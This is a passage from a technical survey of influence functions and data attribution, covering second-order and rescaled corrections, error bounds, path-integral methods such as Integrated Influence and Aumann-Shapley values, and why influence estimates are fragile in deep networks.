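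Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived a version of this in which the weights of the remaining examples rise as the group's weights fall, so that the total stays the same. If the group is a fraction α of the data, their prediction is

(1 − 2α)/(1 − α)² · H⁻¹g + 1/(1 − α)² · H⁻¹BH⁻¹g.

The rescaling is useful for large random groups, for which B is close to αH. When B equals αH, the two terms add up to the Newton step, H⁻¹g/(1 − α). For a random 60% of the data, the correct factor is 2.5, whereas the plain two-term series gives 1.6.

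Basu and colleagues report that their formula requires one more Hessian-vector product. They tested it on logistic regressions, removing groups of 1.6% to 60% of the training data and mostly measuring the effect on a single misclassified test example. On MNIST, when they removed more than 36% of the data at random, the correlation with the retrained result was almost always at least 40% higher than for the first-order formula. For groups drawn from one class, the gain was at least 15% at every size. The single-class result matters more for the hospital question because those groups were coherent.

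They also used the formula to search for the most influential group. Because the formula includes pairwise terms, ranking the examples by score no longer finds this group, so they solved a relaxed optimisation problem instead. On synthetic data, this found groups with more influence than the top examples in the first-order ranking. However, they measured influence with the second-order formula, not by retraining, so the comparison favoured the method that had optimised that formula.

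Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, extended the series to any order. They start from the condition that the gradient of the objective is zero at the trained parameters, which must stay true as the data weights change. Differentiating this condition once with respect to the weights gives the influence function. Differentiating it again gives an equation in which the second derivative of θ̂ appears once, multiplied by H, so we can solve for it with the same H⁻¹ as before. Each further order follows from the lower ones in the same way. For a removal, the first two orders together are

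H⁻¹g + H⁻¹BH⁻¹g − ½ H⁻¹ T[H⁻¹g, H⁻¹g],

where T is the third derivative of the objective, applied twice to the first-order change. Basu and colleagues assume that this last term is small and leave it out. The Newton step leaves it out too, but includes every power of K. A truncated series with the third derivative can therefore do better when the group is small and the loss far from quadratic, and the Newton step when the group holds much of the curvature.

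The method factorises the p × p Hessian only once. For each new set of weights, it then only multiplies matrices or derivatives by vectors, which standard software can do without storing the large arrays of higher derivatives. This suits Giordano and colleagues' aim of approximating cross-validation and the bootstrap, which both refit a model on many reweighted copies of a dataset.

The number of terms needed depends on the group. Suppose the loss is quadratic and the group supplies a share s of the curvature in the relevant direction. After m terms, the error is a fraction sᵐ of the true effect. For a random quarter of the data, s is about 0.25, so the error after two terms is only 6%. For the ten copies, s is 10/11, and it takes 25 terms to reach 90% of the true effect. The series therefore converges quickly for groups whose effects were already easy to predict, but slowly for coherent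 groups. If the loss is not quadratic, the series may not converge.

### Rescaled influence functions

All the corrections so far give up additivity. Rubinstein and Hopkins wanted to keep it, because it lets a user find the group with the largest predicted effect simply by sorting. Their rescaled influence function, or RIF, takes a separate Newton step for each example and adds up the results:

change in θ ≈ Σᵢ (H − Bᵢ)⁻¹ gᵢ,

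where gᵢ and Bᵢ are the gradient and Hessian of one removed example. In linear and logistic regression, each term is the ordinary influence divided by 1 − hᵢ. For logistic regression the leverage is hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ, where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability. No further matrix inversion is needed, and the added running time in their experiments was negligible.

The factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) is close to 1 when examples far outnumber parameters, since the average leverage is then small, but it matters in high dimension. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on five datasets of images, emails and sounds. One had 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features. They removed random sets, clusters, and sets with high influence, each making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and retrained each time. RIF predictions were close to both the Newton step and the true effect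 on nearly every dataset, whereas the influence function usually predicted too small a change. The exceptions were the sound recordings and the smallest samples of a film review dataset, where RIF also made visible errors. With strong regularisation, RIF and the influence function agreed.

These results also help explain the high rank correlations that Koh and colleagues found. If most examples have similar leverage, RIF is roughly a constant times the influence function, so the influence function can still rank groups well. But on photographs of cats and dogs, the relationship between influence and actual effect varied with how the groups were chosen, and the influence function ranked them in the wrong order, while RIF remained accurate.

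In another experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins copied a test image into the training set with the wrong label and predicted the effect of removing it. The influence function underestimated the effect, and RIF came much closer. A single removal is the most favourable case for RIF because there are no interactions between removed examples to miss.

RIF works for groups only if those interactions are weak. The theorem in *Rescaled Influence Functions* bounds the gap between RIF and the Newton step under two main conditions. The first is that no single example supplies nearly all the curvature in any direction, and the second is that the cross-leverage between different examples is small. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so data resembling random noise meets the second condition. For such data, with somewhat more examples than features, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate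 that RIF is accurate when the number of removals is well below n/√p. For 9,600 examples with 2,048 features, n/√p is about 210 examples, or 2% of the data, ignoring constant factors.

The ten copies are as far from perpendicular as possible. Here are the predicted falls in θ when we remove one, five or all ten of them:

| Method | Change in θ | Additive? | One | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
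| Influence function | H⁻¹g | Yes | 0.0083 | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| RIF | Σᵢ (H − Bᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ | Yes | 0.0091 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| Series, two terms | H⁻¹g + H⁻¹BH⁻¹g | No | 0.0090 | 0.060 | 0.158 |
| Series, ten terms | | No | 0.0091 | 0.076 | 0.559 |
| Newton step | (H − B)⁻¹g | No | 0.0091 | 0.076 | 0.909 |
| Retraining | | | 0.0091 | 0.076 | 0.909 |

(The series here is the plain one. The version by Basu and colleagues divides by 1 − α, which is zero when no examples remain.)

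The Newton step for the whole group gives the exact answer of 0.909, while ten Newton steps for single copies add up to only 0.091. They differ because RIF uses only the ten diagonal entries of the matrix K, which describe how much each copy affects its own residual. The other ninety entries describe how much the copies affect one another's residuals, and a method that handles each example separately cannot take them into account. All 100 entries equal 1/11. The theorem's conditions reflect this limitation by allowing at most five of these copies to be removed.

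No fixed score for a copy can be right both when one copy is removed and when all ten are, so better scores would not solve the problem.

### How the errors grow

A bound on the error of these formulas is useful when checking them by retraining is impractical. One use is in machine unlearning, where a developer updates a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. Some methods estimate the retrained model with a formula, then add enough random noise to hide the estimate's possible error. A looser bound requires more noise, which makes the model worse.

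The older bounds, including the one by Koh and colleagues, are very loose. They assume global strong convexity, meaning that the curvature of the loss is above some positive minimum everywhere. Logistic regression does not satisfy this without a regulariser, because the curvature of its loss decays exponentially as the parameters grow. A regulariser guarantees a minimum curvature of λ, but the bound then contains 1/λ³, which is large because λ is small in practice. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, calculate that when regularisation is chosen for the best test performance, the older bound does not shrink as the dataset grows.

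Their own theorem needs minimum curvature only in a region around the Newton estimate. The proof has three steps:

1. If the Hessian were constant along the Newton step, the gradient of the new objective would be exactly zero at the end of it. If the Hessian changes only a little, the gradient there is at most some small number C_h.
2. Suppose the curvature is at least 1/C_op everywhere within a distance r of the Newton estimate. If the retrained model lay outside this region, the gradient would have to change by at least r/C_op on the way to it. When C_h is less than r/C_op this is impossible, so the retrained model lies inside.
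3. Inside the region, a gradient of at most C_h and a curvature of at least 1/C_op put the retrained model within a distance of C_h·C_op.

These conditions depend only on the loss near the original model and the Newton estimate, so in principle we can check them for a particular group without retraining. The older conditions required knowing the loss in regions that might include the unknown retrained model.

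Rubinstein and Hopkins then worked out how fast the errors grow for logistic regression on features drawn from a normal distribution. The table gives distances between the parameter estimates when k of n training examples are removed and the model has p parameters. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Distance | Average over random groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | kp/n² | (k² + kp)/n² |
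| Influence function to Newton step | (k + p)√(kp)/n² | (k² + k^½ p^(3/2))/n² |

These upper and lower bounds match, so they give the true growth rate. With 100 parameters and one removal, the gap between the influence function and the Newton step is about ten times the Newton step's error. With 100 removals, the ratio falls to about two. For the worst group, the Newton step loses its advantage once the removals outnumber the parameters, because both errors then grow as k²/n².

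In the same analysis, RIF is about as accurate as the Newton step for the worst group. For large random groups it needs a further factor of n/(n − k), which accounts for the general loss of curvature, as the rescaling by Basu and colleagues does. With this factor the method stays additive among groups of the same size, but the factor doesn't correct the prediction for the copies. With five of the ten removed, the factor is 2 and the predicted fall becomes 0.091, but the true fall is 0.076. Doubling would be right if half the curvature were lost, but the regulariser's share remains.

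Rubinstein and Hopkins, who presented this work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, say it resolves open questions from the 2019 study. It does explain why the Newton step is more accurate, but the rates hold only when k and p are both much smaller than √n, and the influence function is already accurate in that range. Removing a random group moves the parameters by roughly √(kp)/n, so the relative error of the influence function is roughly (k + p)/n. With a million examples, k and p must be well below 1,000, which puts this error well below 0.2%. The hospital with 200 of 20,000 patients is outside the range, because √20,000 is about 141. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect their upper bounds to stay close to the true values when a constant fraction of the data is removed, but they have not proved it.

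The normal distribution is also a limitation. It produces no clusters, so even the worst group in it is far less coherent than the patients of a hospital that treats a rare condition.

### How far the corrections reach

In convex models, closed formulas can work well beyond small changes to the data weights. Least squares is the clearest case, and Koh and colleagues' experiments with groups of up to a quarter of the data support the same conclusion for logistic regression. The Newton step for the whole group is the formula that works for removals this large. It has to be calculated separately for each group, and it doesn't give a single example a score that stays valid whatever else is removed. RIF does give such scores, but Rubinstein and Hopkins tested them only up to 5% of the data.

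The Newton step depends on the remaining curvature, H − B, being positive in every direction and known accurately. Neural networks often have more parameters than the data can determine, so H has almost no curvature in some directions. The usual remedy is to add a damping constant to the Hessian. This constant often makes little difference to the influence function, but it can determine the result of the Newton step. Suppose a group supplies all the curvature in some direction, equal to 1 before damping, and the damping constant is 0.01. Removing the group leaves a curvature of 0.01, so the Newton step in that direction is 101 times the influence prediction. With damping of 0.001, it is 1,001 times the prediction. This calculation is correct if the constant was a regulariser used in training. If the researcher added it afterwards to stabilise the inversion, the predicted effect depends on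 an arbitrary choice, particularly for the coherent groups that need the correction.

The Hessian must also stay nearly constant between the original model and the Newton estimate. This is plausible for a logistic regression with fixed features. A deep network learns its features from the data, so removing a large coherent group may change those features and therefore the Hessian. The second step of the proof uses convexity to show that the retrained model can't be far away, but a deep network's loss isn't convex.

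The RIF experiments used deep networks only to produce features. Pretrained networks turned the photographs, film reviews and sounds into lists of numbers, and Rubinstein and Hopkins removed examples only from the training data of the logistic regression fitted to those numbers. Their results are therefore good evidence about retraining a network's last layer, but not about the effect of removing data that shaped the other layers. Rubinstein and Hopkins also note that their theorems do not directly apply to neural networks.

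Basu and colleagues removed groups from the training data of a small network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, using a damping constant of 0.01. Both the first-order and the second-order formula underestimated the effects of random and coherent groups. The second-order formula was marginally better, but neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

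## Adding up influence along a path between two datasets

The influence function and the Newton step both extrapolate from one trained model. When the change to the data is large, we can instead divide it into many small changes, recompute the local influence after each one, and add up the results.

### The path identity

Let w(t) be a list of data weights that moves gradually from some starting dataset at t = 0 to the full dataset at t = 1. If the behaviour f changes smoothly on the way, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

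f(w(1)) − f(w(0)) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂wᵢ(w(t)) · wᵢ′(t) dt.

The left side is the difference we could measure by training on each dataset. On the right, ∂f/∂wᵢ(w(t)) is the influence function at an intermediate dataset, calculated from the model trained on that dataset, and wᵢ′(t) is the rate at which example i's weight changes there. The identity is exact however far apart the two datasets are. Each example's integral is its score, and the scores add up to the whole difference.

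For the ten copies, we raise all the weights together from 0 to 1. At time t the total weight is 10t, and the slope for each copy is 1/(10t + 1)². The slope starts at 1, when no other copy is raising θ yet, and falls to 1/121 at the full dataset. Its integral is 1/11, or 0.091, so the ten scores sum to 10/11, the full 0.909. Linear extrapolation gave only 0.083 because it used the final slope along the whole path.

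If the slope hardly changes along the path, the final slope is good enough. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2018) proves that, under smoothness and curvature conditions, the error of the first-order formula is at most a constant times δ², where δ measures the size of the reweighting. Giordano and colleagues bound this error using the second derivative at weights between the original and new ones.

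The identity requires the trained solution to move smoothly. The implicit function theorem guarantees this near any solution where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible. *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods* (2025) relies on the same theorem to move from an easy training problem to a hard one by blending their losses. But the theorem only covers a neighbourhood, so its conditions must hold at every point along the path. In neural networks, smoothness can also depend on details of the training procedure. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) had to add a tiny constant inside a square root in the update rule to make derivatives with respect to the data weights finite.

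Adding up influence still works when the path has kinks, as long as it has no jumps. The Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so its solution has kinks where a feature enters or leaves the model. Jiao and Lee (2024), in *Assessment of Case Influence in the Lasso*, lower the weight of one observation from 1 to 0 and find each point at which the set of selected features changes. Between these points the coefficients are linear in a simple function of the weight, so following the path piece by piece gives the exact leave-one-out model without refitting from scratch. *Cross validation for penalized quantile regression with a case-weight adjusted solution path* (2019) had already used such a path to compute every leave-one-out fit of a quantile regression.

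### Integrated Influence

*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) applies the path identity to machine learning but varies the labels instead of the weights. The paper motivates its method with a regression in which a training point A lies exactly on the fitted curve, close to a test point B. Removing A and retraining leaves the curve unchanged, because A's neighbours already determine its shape there. The leave-one-out effect of A on B is therefore zero, although A and its neighbours together determine the prediction at B.

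Zero is the correct answer to the question of what happens if A alone is missing. The objection is to treating it as a description of A's role. Yang and colleagues say that leaving out one example removes only its unique information and keeps whatever it shares with the others. To remove both, they change the whole dataset at once:

1. Choose a baseline dataset, the reference against which to measure the contribution of the real data. It has the same examples with the same features, but different labels.
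2. Connect each baseline label to the real one by a path yᵢ(t), normally a straight line.
3. At each t, consider the model trained on the intermediate labels, and calculate how a small change in each label would affect the loss on the test example.
4. Integrate these effects from t = 0 to t = 1.

The score of example i is

I(i) = −∫₀¹ G(t) H(t)⁻¹ Jᵢ(t) yᵢ′(t) dt.

G(t) is the gradient of the test loss at the intermediate model, H(t) is the Hessian of the training loss there, and Jᵢ(t) measures how the example's gradient changes with its label. If the models are exact, the scores add up to the difference in test loss between the real and baseline models.

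Training a model for every t is impossible, so they use K points on the path and replace the integral with a sum. They work backwards from the trained model, shifting the labels slightly towards the baseline at each step, and assume that one epoch (one pass through the data) is enough to reach the new optimum. They also approximate the Hessian from gradients and, for neural networks, compress it to 256 dimensions.

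The baseline labels come from machine unlearning, which starts from the trained model and adjusts its parameters to raise the loss on the test example while keeping the training loss low. The adjusted model's predictions on the training examples become the baseline labels. Constant or shuffled labels would also erase the information, but they are much further from the real labels, which lengthens the path and increases the approximation error.

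The integral reduces to the ordinary influence formula if we replace each label with one that makes the example's gradient zero and treat G and H as constant. For squared error, that label is the trained model's prediction, so a perfectly fitted example's label does not change and its score is zero. In the ten-copies example, the prediction is 10/11, so each label changes by 1/11. The parameter changes by 1/11 per unit of label, so the score is the product, 1/121, as before.

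With a baseline label of 0 instead, each copy scores 1/11, the same as on the weight path. But changing five labels from 1 to 0 lowers θ by 0.455, whereas removing those five copies lowers it by 0.076, because the relabelled copies still contribute their curvature and now pull θ towards zero. A label path therefore shows what would have happened if the hospital's patients had had different outcomes, not what would have happened without those patients.

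Rewriting labels is a different intervention from reweighting examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used influence scores to choose training examples and then rewrote their responses. This had larger and longer-lasting effects than rewriting examples chosen by other methods. The influence function can evidently help find labels worth changing, even though it is derived for changes to example weights.

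### The experiments

Yang and colleagues compared their method with the influence function and TracIn, which adds up the similarity of training and test gradients at points during training. On the classification tasks, they also included TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS. To compute the LDS, they trained 5,000 models on random subsets.

The first task was linear regression on synthetic data with 100 examples and 10 features, with results averaged over 100 trials. The second used a four-layer network trained on 5,000 MNIST images and tested on 1,000.

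| LDS | Integrated Influence | Influence function | TracIn | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, training noise 0.1, test noise 1 | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.815 | |
| Regression, training noise 1, test noise 1 | 0.744 | 0.634 | 0.607 | |
| Regression, training noise 1, test noise 0.1 | 0.768 | 0.423 | 0.405 | |
| MNIST network | 0.164 | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.112 |

The regression results are little evidence for integrating along a path, because the path has almost no effect on them. In linear regression, the Hessian doesn't depend on the labels, and the gradient of the test loss always points along the test example's features. Moving along the path changes only the length of that gradient, which multiplies every training example's score by the same factor and so leaves the LDS unchanged. The improvement must come from using the unlearned model's prediction, instead of the trained model's, as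 the baseline against which each label is compared.

On MNIST, Integrated Influence beat TracIn, the next best method, by about 18%, but all the scores are low. Noise may be part of the reason, since each subset had only one training run. The paper does not give the drop fraction or the number of points K, so it is hard to compare these scores with others or to tell how much the intermediate models contributed.

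The network experiment also departs from the label path, because a mixed label such as 90% "four" and 10% "nine" produces very large gradients when the model is nearly certain of "four". Yang and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the mixed label that belongs to the original class. In this example, that multiplies the original loss by 0.9, effectively giving the example a weight of 0.9. For classification, their label path becomes a weight path, on which each example's weight starts at the probability the unlearned model gives its true class.

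Another experiment tested how well Integrated Influence finds wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 1,000 images and ranked the images by their influence on their own loss. They measured the AUC, the probability that a mislabelled image ranks above a correctly labelled one. Integrated Influence scored slightly higher than the influence function on MNIST (0.885 against 0.869) and slightly higher than TRAK on CIFAR-10 (0.736 against 0.728). None of the experiments removed a coherent group of images or checked whether the scores add up to the change in test loss, which is the main property the integral is meant to provide.

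### The Aumann-Shapley value

Game theorists arrived at the same integral while studying how to divide a payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is their marginal contribution, averaged over all orders in which the players could join. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended it to games with a continuum of players who are individually insignificant, such as the small shareholders of a corporation.

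*Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) describes the Aumann-Shapley value as a player's expected contribution to a "perfect sample" of the population, whose size t is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A perfect sample of size 0.3 contains 30% of every kind of player. This gives fractional data weights a natural meaning, since a dataset in which every example has weight 0.3 is a perfect sample of the full dataset. To compute the value, we integrate the slope along the straight path on which all the weights rise together, as we did for the ten copies.

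Neyman also states when ordinary Shapley values approach this integral. The payoff must be a smooth function of a few totals, and each player must contribute only a small part of each total. Ridge regression has this form because its parameters depend on the data only through two sums. For a large dataset in which no example dominates, the integral should therefore closely approximate the Shapley value without requiring training on thousands of subsets.

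The Aumann-Shapley and Shapley values can differ a lot when one example is large. Suppose we merge nine of the ten copies into a single example with nine times the loss. The Aumann-Shapley value gives this example 0.818 and the remaining copy 0.091, the same as before the merge. The Shapley value gives them 0.655 and 0.255, because the small example now comes first in half of the orders, where it raises θ from 0 to 0.5. Guillermo Owen's formula also writes the Shapley value as an integral over t, but the results differ because t is now the probability that each other example is present in full. *DU-Shapley* (2023) applies this formula to the valuation of datasets.

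### Choosing the baseline and the path

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) brought the Aumann-Shapley integral into machine learning for a different purpose, dividing a prediction among the features of an input. Its method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one. Any other path would also give scores that add up to the full difference, a property known as completeness. The scores themselves depend on the route and on where it starts, and the same is true for training data:

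| Baseline and path for the ten copies | Score per copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| No copies, all weights raised together | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| No copies, weights raised one at a time | From 0.5 (first) to 0.009 (last) | 0.909 |
| Five copies, the other five raised together | 0.015 for each of the five | 0.076 |
| Ten copies labelled 10/11, labels raised to 1 | 0.0083 | 0.083 |
| Ten copies labelled −1, labels raised to 1 | 0.182 | 1.818 |

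Every row is exact. There are good arguments for the straight path. It treats identical examples alike, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reviews several sets of axioms that single out the Aumann-Shapley method, which uses the straight path. The path makes no difference if the response function is a sum of separate functions of each weight, as *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) shows for functions of that form in general. But then the examples do not interact, and adding up leave-one-out effects already gives the right answer.

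These axioms take the baseline as given, so someone has to choose it. An empty dataset is a natural choice for measuring the effect of all the data, and the dataset without one hospital's patients is a natural choice for measuring the effect of those patients. The unlearned baseline in *Integrated Influence* is harder to interpret. It differs for each test example, and its labels come from a model altered to do badly on that example, so scores for two test examples measure contributions against different imaginary datasets.

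Scores computed for one baseline also don't predict what happens at another, because no fixed score per copy is right for removals of every size. To get the right answer for removing five copies, we have to follow a new path on which only those five weights change. The integral is exact for one chosen difference, so each new difference needs its own integral.

### When the path breaks

The path can also fail to exist. Take a model with one parameter and the loss

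θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 − hθ,

where h is the net pull of the data. At h = 0 the loss has two minima, at θ = 1 and θ = −1. Suppose training found θ = 1, and that removing a group of examples lowers h to −0.4. The curvature at any minimum is 3θ² − 1, which is 2 at the start, so the local slope is 1/2 and the influence function predicts θ = 0.8. The Newton step makes the same prediction, because the term hθ has no curvature and removing it leaves the Hessian unchanged.

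Here is what happens if we lower h gradually and follow the minimum:

| h | Actual θ | Local slope | θ predicted from h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 5.3 | 0.81 |
| −0.4 | −1.16 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The minimum becomes shallower as h falls and vanishes at h = −0.385. The only minimum left is on the other side, near θ = −1.16 at h = −0.4. The jump accounts for −1.73 of the total change of −2.16. Adding up local influence before and after the jump explains only the remaining fifth. With more intermediate models, we could locate the jump more precisely, but we still would not know how to divide it among the examples.

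The direction of the path also matters. If we raise h back to 0, θ goes to −1, not to 1, and stays negative until h passes +0.385. A path that starts from the baseline and adds the data back may therefore end at a different model from the one we want to explain. *Integrated Influence* avoids this by starting from the trained model. But each intermediate model starts from the previous one, so it tends to stay in the same valley even where retraining from scratch would lead to another. For example, at h = −0.2, well before any minimum vanishes, there are minima at both θ = 0.88 and θ = −1.09.

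A detour can avoid the break. We could raise h slightly, strengthen the regulariser until the loss has a single minimum, lower h to −0.4, and then return the regulariser to its original strength. The solution then moves smoothly to −1.16, so the path identity holds and completeness is restored. However, if the detour raises h to 0.1 and adds θ² to the loss, only −0.41 of the data's total effect is attributed to the changes in h. The other −1.75 is attributed to the regulariser, even though it ends at its original strength.

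Game theory suggests a better way to divide a jump. In a weighted majority game, the payoff is 0 until a coalition's votes reach a quota, and 1 from then on. The slope is zero everywhere except at the quota, so integrating it assigns nothing to any voter. The Shapley value instead averages each voter's contribution over random orders, and any voter may be the one who reaches the quota. Neyman reports that when all voters are small compared with the quota and with the votes beyond it, each coalition's total Shapley value is close to its share of the votes. *Values and Derivatives* similarly uses averaging to extend the perfect-sample formula to games without derivatives. Averaging over subsets of the data can divide a jump in the same way, provided that each subset leads to one definite model.

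How often real training data produces such breaks is an empirical question. Networks can change abruptly during training, but these changes happen over time with the data fixed, so they do not by themselves show that the final model jumps as the data weights vary.

### What the path costs

The influence function needs one trained model. *Integrated Influence* needs K − 1 more, each with its own gradients and Hessian, plus an unlearned model to define the baseline. The baseline depends on the test example, so this extra work must be repeated for each test example. In the MNIST experiment, unlearning took five epochs and ordinary training took 50, so finding baselines for 1,000 test images would take as many epochs as 100 training runs. A baseline shared by all test examples, such as the dataset without one hospital's data, would need only one set of intermediate models.

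Yang and colleagues report that a small K is enough for an accurate estimate, but whether it is depends on how much the slope changes along the path. Their rule evaluates the slope at the end of each step nearer the real data. On the weight path for the ten copies, where the true total is 0.909, this gives 0.083 with one step, 0.56 with ten and 0.86 with a hundred. Evaluating the slope at the middle of each step is much more accurate, giving 0.84 with ten steps. Most of the change happens while the weights are small, so putting more points there would help.

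For ridge regression, the whole calculation is closed-form because the solution has a formula at every set of weights. For other models, only the slope at each point has a closed formula, and evaluating it requires the model trained at that point. The path also has to reach the baseline, or come close to it. A developer who trains a model without the hospital's patients can measure their group effect by subtraction, so the integral is only needed to divide that effect among the patients.

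## Which question influence functions answer in a neural network

The path integral and the corrections for large removals both start from the influence function at a trained model. If the model is convex, the influence function is the slope of the response function. The formula can still be computed for a deep network, but its derivation fails there, and researchers disagree about what the result measures.

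### Three failed assumptions

The derivation assumed that the loss has one minimum, that training reaches it, and that the Hessian there has an inverse.

A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. Removing data can create this dependence on the starting point. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and is trained with squared error on two examples. It predicts a for the first example, whose target is 1, and a + b for the second, whose target is 3. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 fits both examples and ends at a = 1 and b = 2. Without the first example, every pair with a + b = 3 is a minimum. Gradient descent from zero then raises a and b equally until both reach 1.5, so the prediction for the removed example goes from 1 to 1.5. Starting from the trained model leaves both parameters unchanged,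 because 1 + 2 is already 3. The influence function also predicts no change, because the trained model fits the removed example exactly and that example's loss gradient is therefore zero.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues call retraining from the initial parameters a cold start and continuing from the trained parameters a warm start. The influence function describes the neighbourhood of the trained parameters, so it relates more closely to the warm start. In a strongly convex model, both starts lead to the same final parameters.

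Because the loss has many minima, it also has flat directions, in which the curvature is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the curvature may be negative in some directions, and the formula then gives a step towards a maximum in those directions.

Developers often stop training early, to save compute or to avoid overfitting. If they then continue training the model without one example, most of the change comes from the extra training and only a little from the missing example.

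### What damping does

With a damping constant γ added to every curvature, the influence formula becomes

−∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

A large enough γ makes the matrix invertible, but it also changes what the formula estimates. Let g be the gradient of the removed example and Δ the change in the parameters. The damped estimate is the Δ that minimises

½ ΔᵀHΔ − gᵀΔ + ½ γ‖Δ‖².

The first two terms are the quadratic approximation behind the ordinary influence function. The third penalises any movement away from the trained parameters θ̂. This penalty is used only in the estimate, unlike weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training.

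In a direction with curvature c, damping multiplies the predicted change by c/(c + γ). With γ = 0.01, a direction of curvature 1 keeps 99% of its predicted change, one of curvature 0.01 keeps half, and one of curvature 0.0001 keeps 1%. The damped formula predicts that the model hardly moves along nearly flat directions, which is where cold and warm starts can end far apart. Bae and colleagues compare the effect to retraining for a limited number of steps from the trained model, since gradient descent also moves slowly where the loss is nearly flat.

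When γ is much larger than every curvature, the Hessian stops mattering and the score becomes the dot product of two gradients, divided by γ. The choice of damping can therefore change which examples rank highest. Koh and Liang had reported that LiSSA, an iterative method for the inverse Hessian, was more accurate than conjugate gradients, another iterative method. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which had used different damping strengths for the two methods.

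### The fragility results

Koh and Liang's success with a 2,616-parameter network encouraged others to apply the formula to much larger ones. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether that was justified. (Basu and Feizi had also worked on the second-order group formula.)

They began with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on Iris, a set of flower measurements. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained with weight decay, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening the layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it and raised the largest curvature of the loss. Replacing the exact Hessian with an iterative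 approximation made little further difference, so most of the error on Iris came from the influence formula.

They then tested image classifiers. For each classifier, they took the test image with the highest loss, found the 40 training images with the largest influence on it, and removed them one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations between the predicted and measured changes in loss.

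| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | | |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With 40 removals, a correlation below about 0.3 is hard to tell from zero. The decline with depth is fairly clear, but weight decay did not always help, since two of the networks did better on CIFAR-10 without it. For the small convolutional network, the correlation also varied from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it dropped sharply when the researchers removed low-influence training images instead of the most influential ones.

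On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations between predicted and measured effects were below 0.15 for two test images. The measurements were as doubtful as the predictions, because training the original model for two more epochs on all the data lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679, which could hide the effect of removing a single training image. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images instead, so that the effects would be large enough to measure.

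Their own group tests were preliminary and discouraging. On Iris, predictions were accurate for small groups but poor for larger ones. For ResNet-18, correlations across group sizes were between 0.01 and 0.21 on MNIST and between 0.01 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs with 100 classes. Koh and colleagues had found far higher group correlations for logistic regression.

All these results came from retraining with a warm start, which for the large networks meant continuing from the trained parameters for about 5% or 6% of the original steps. Basu and colleagues report that training from scratch gave similar correlations where they checked. The predictions were poor even though a warm start should favour the influence function.

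### Splitting the gap into five parts

Bae and colleagues accepted that influence functions predict retraining badly in neural networks and asked why. They defined a series of procedures that lead from retraining to the influence formula, and measured how much the result changes at each step:

1. Start from the trained parameters instead of the initial ones (the warm-start gap).
2. Penalise distance from the trained parameters, as damping does (the proximity gap).
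3. Replace the training loss with one that the trained parameters already minimise, so that further training has no effect of its own (the non-convergence gap).
4. Replace the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one (the linearisation error).
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately, because an exact solution takes too much computation (the solver error).

They call the first three "gaps" because each changes the problem being solved. Only the last two are errors in solving it.

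To measure them, they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the networks' outputs after each procedure. They did this for small regression networks, image classifiers, an autoencoder and a two-layer transformer language model. The three gaps dominated in all of these networks, and in most of them the two errors were at least ten times smaller. The non-convergence gap was the largest part for the transformer, which they had stopped training after ten epochs because it began to overfit. In a regularised logistic regression, all five parts were small.

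They also varied the share of training data removed for a small MNIST network. As they removed more, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew. The errors were small for removing one example, but the experiment gives no reason to expect small errors for removing a hospital's data.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The third procedure on the list, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), gives the model that the influence formula approximates if we ignore the two errors.

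Write yᵢ(θ) for the network's output on example i, and ŷᵢ for its output at the trained parameters θ̂, whether or not training had finished. To remove example z, the PBRF minimises

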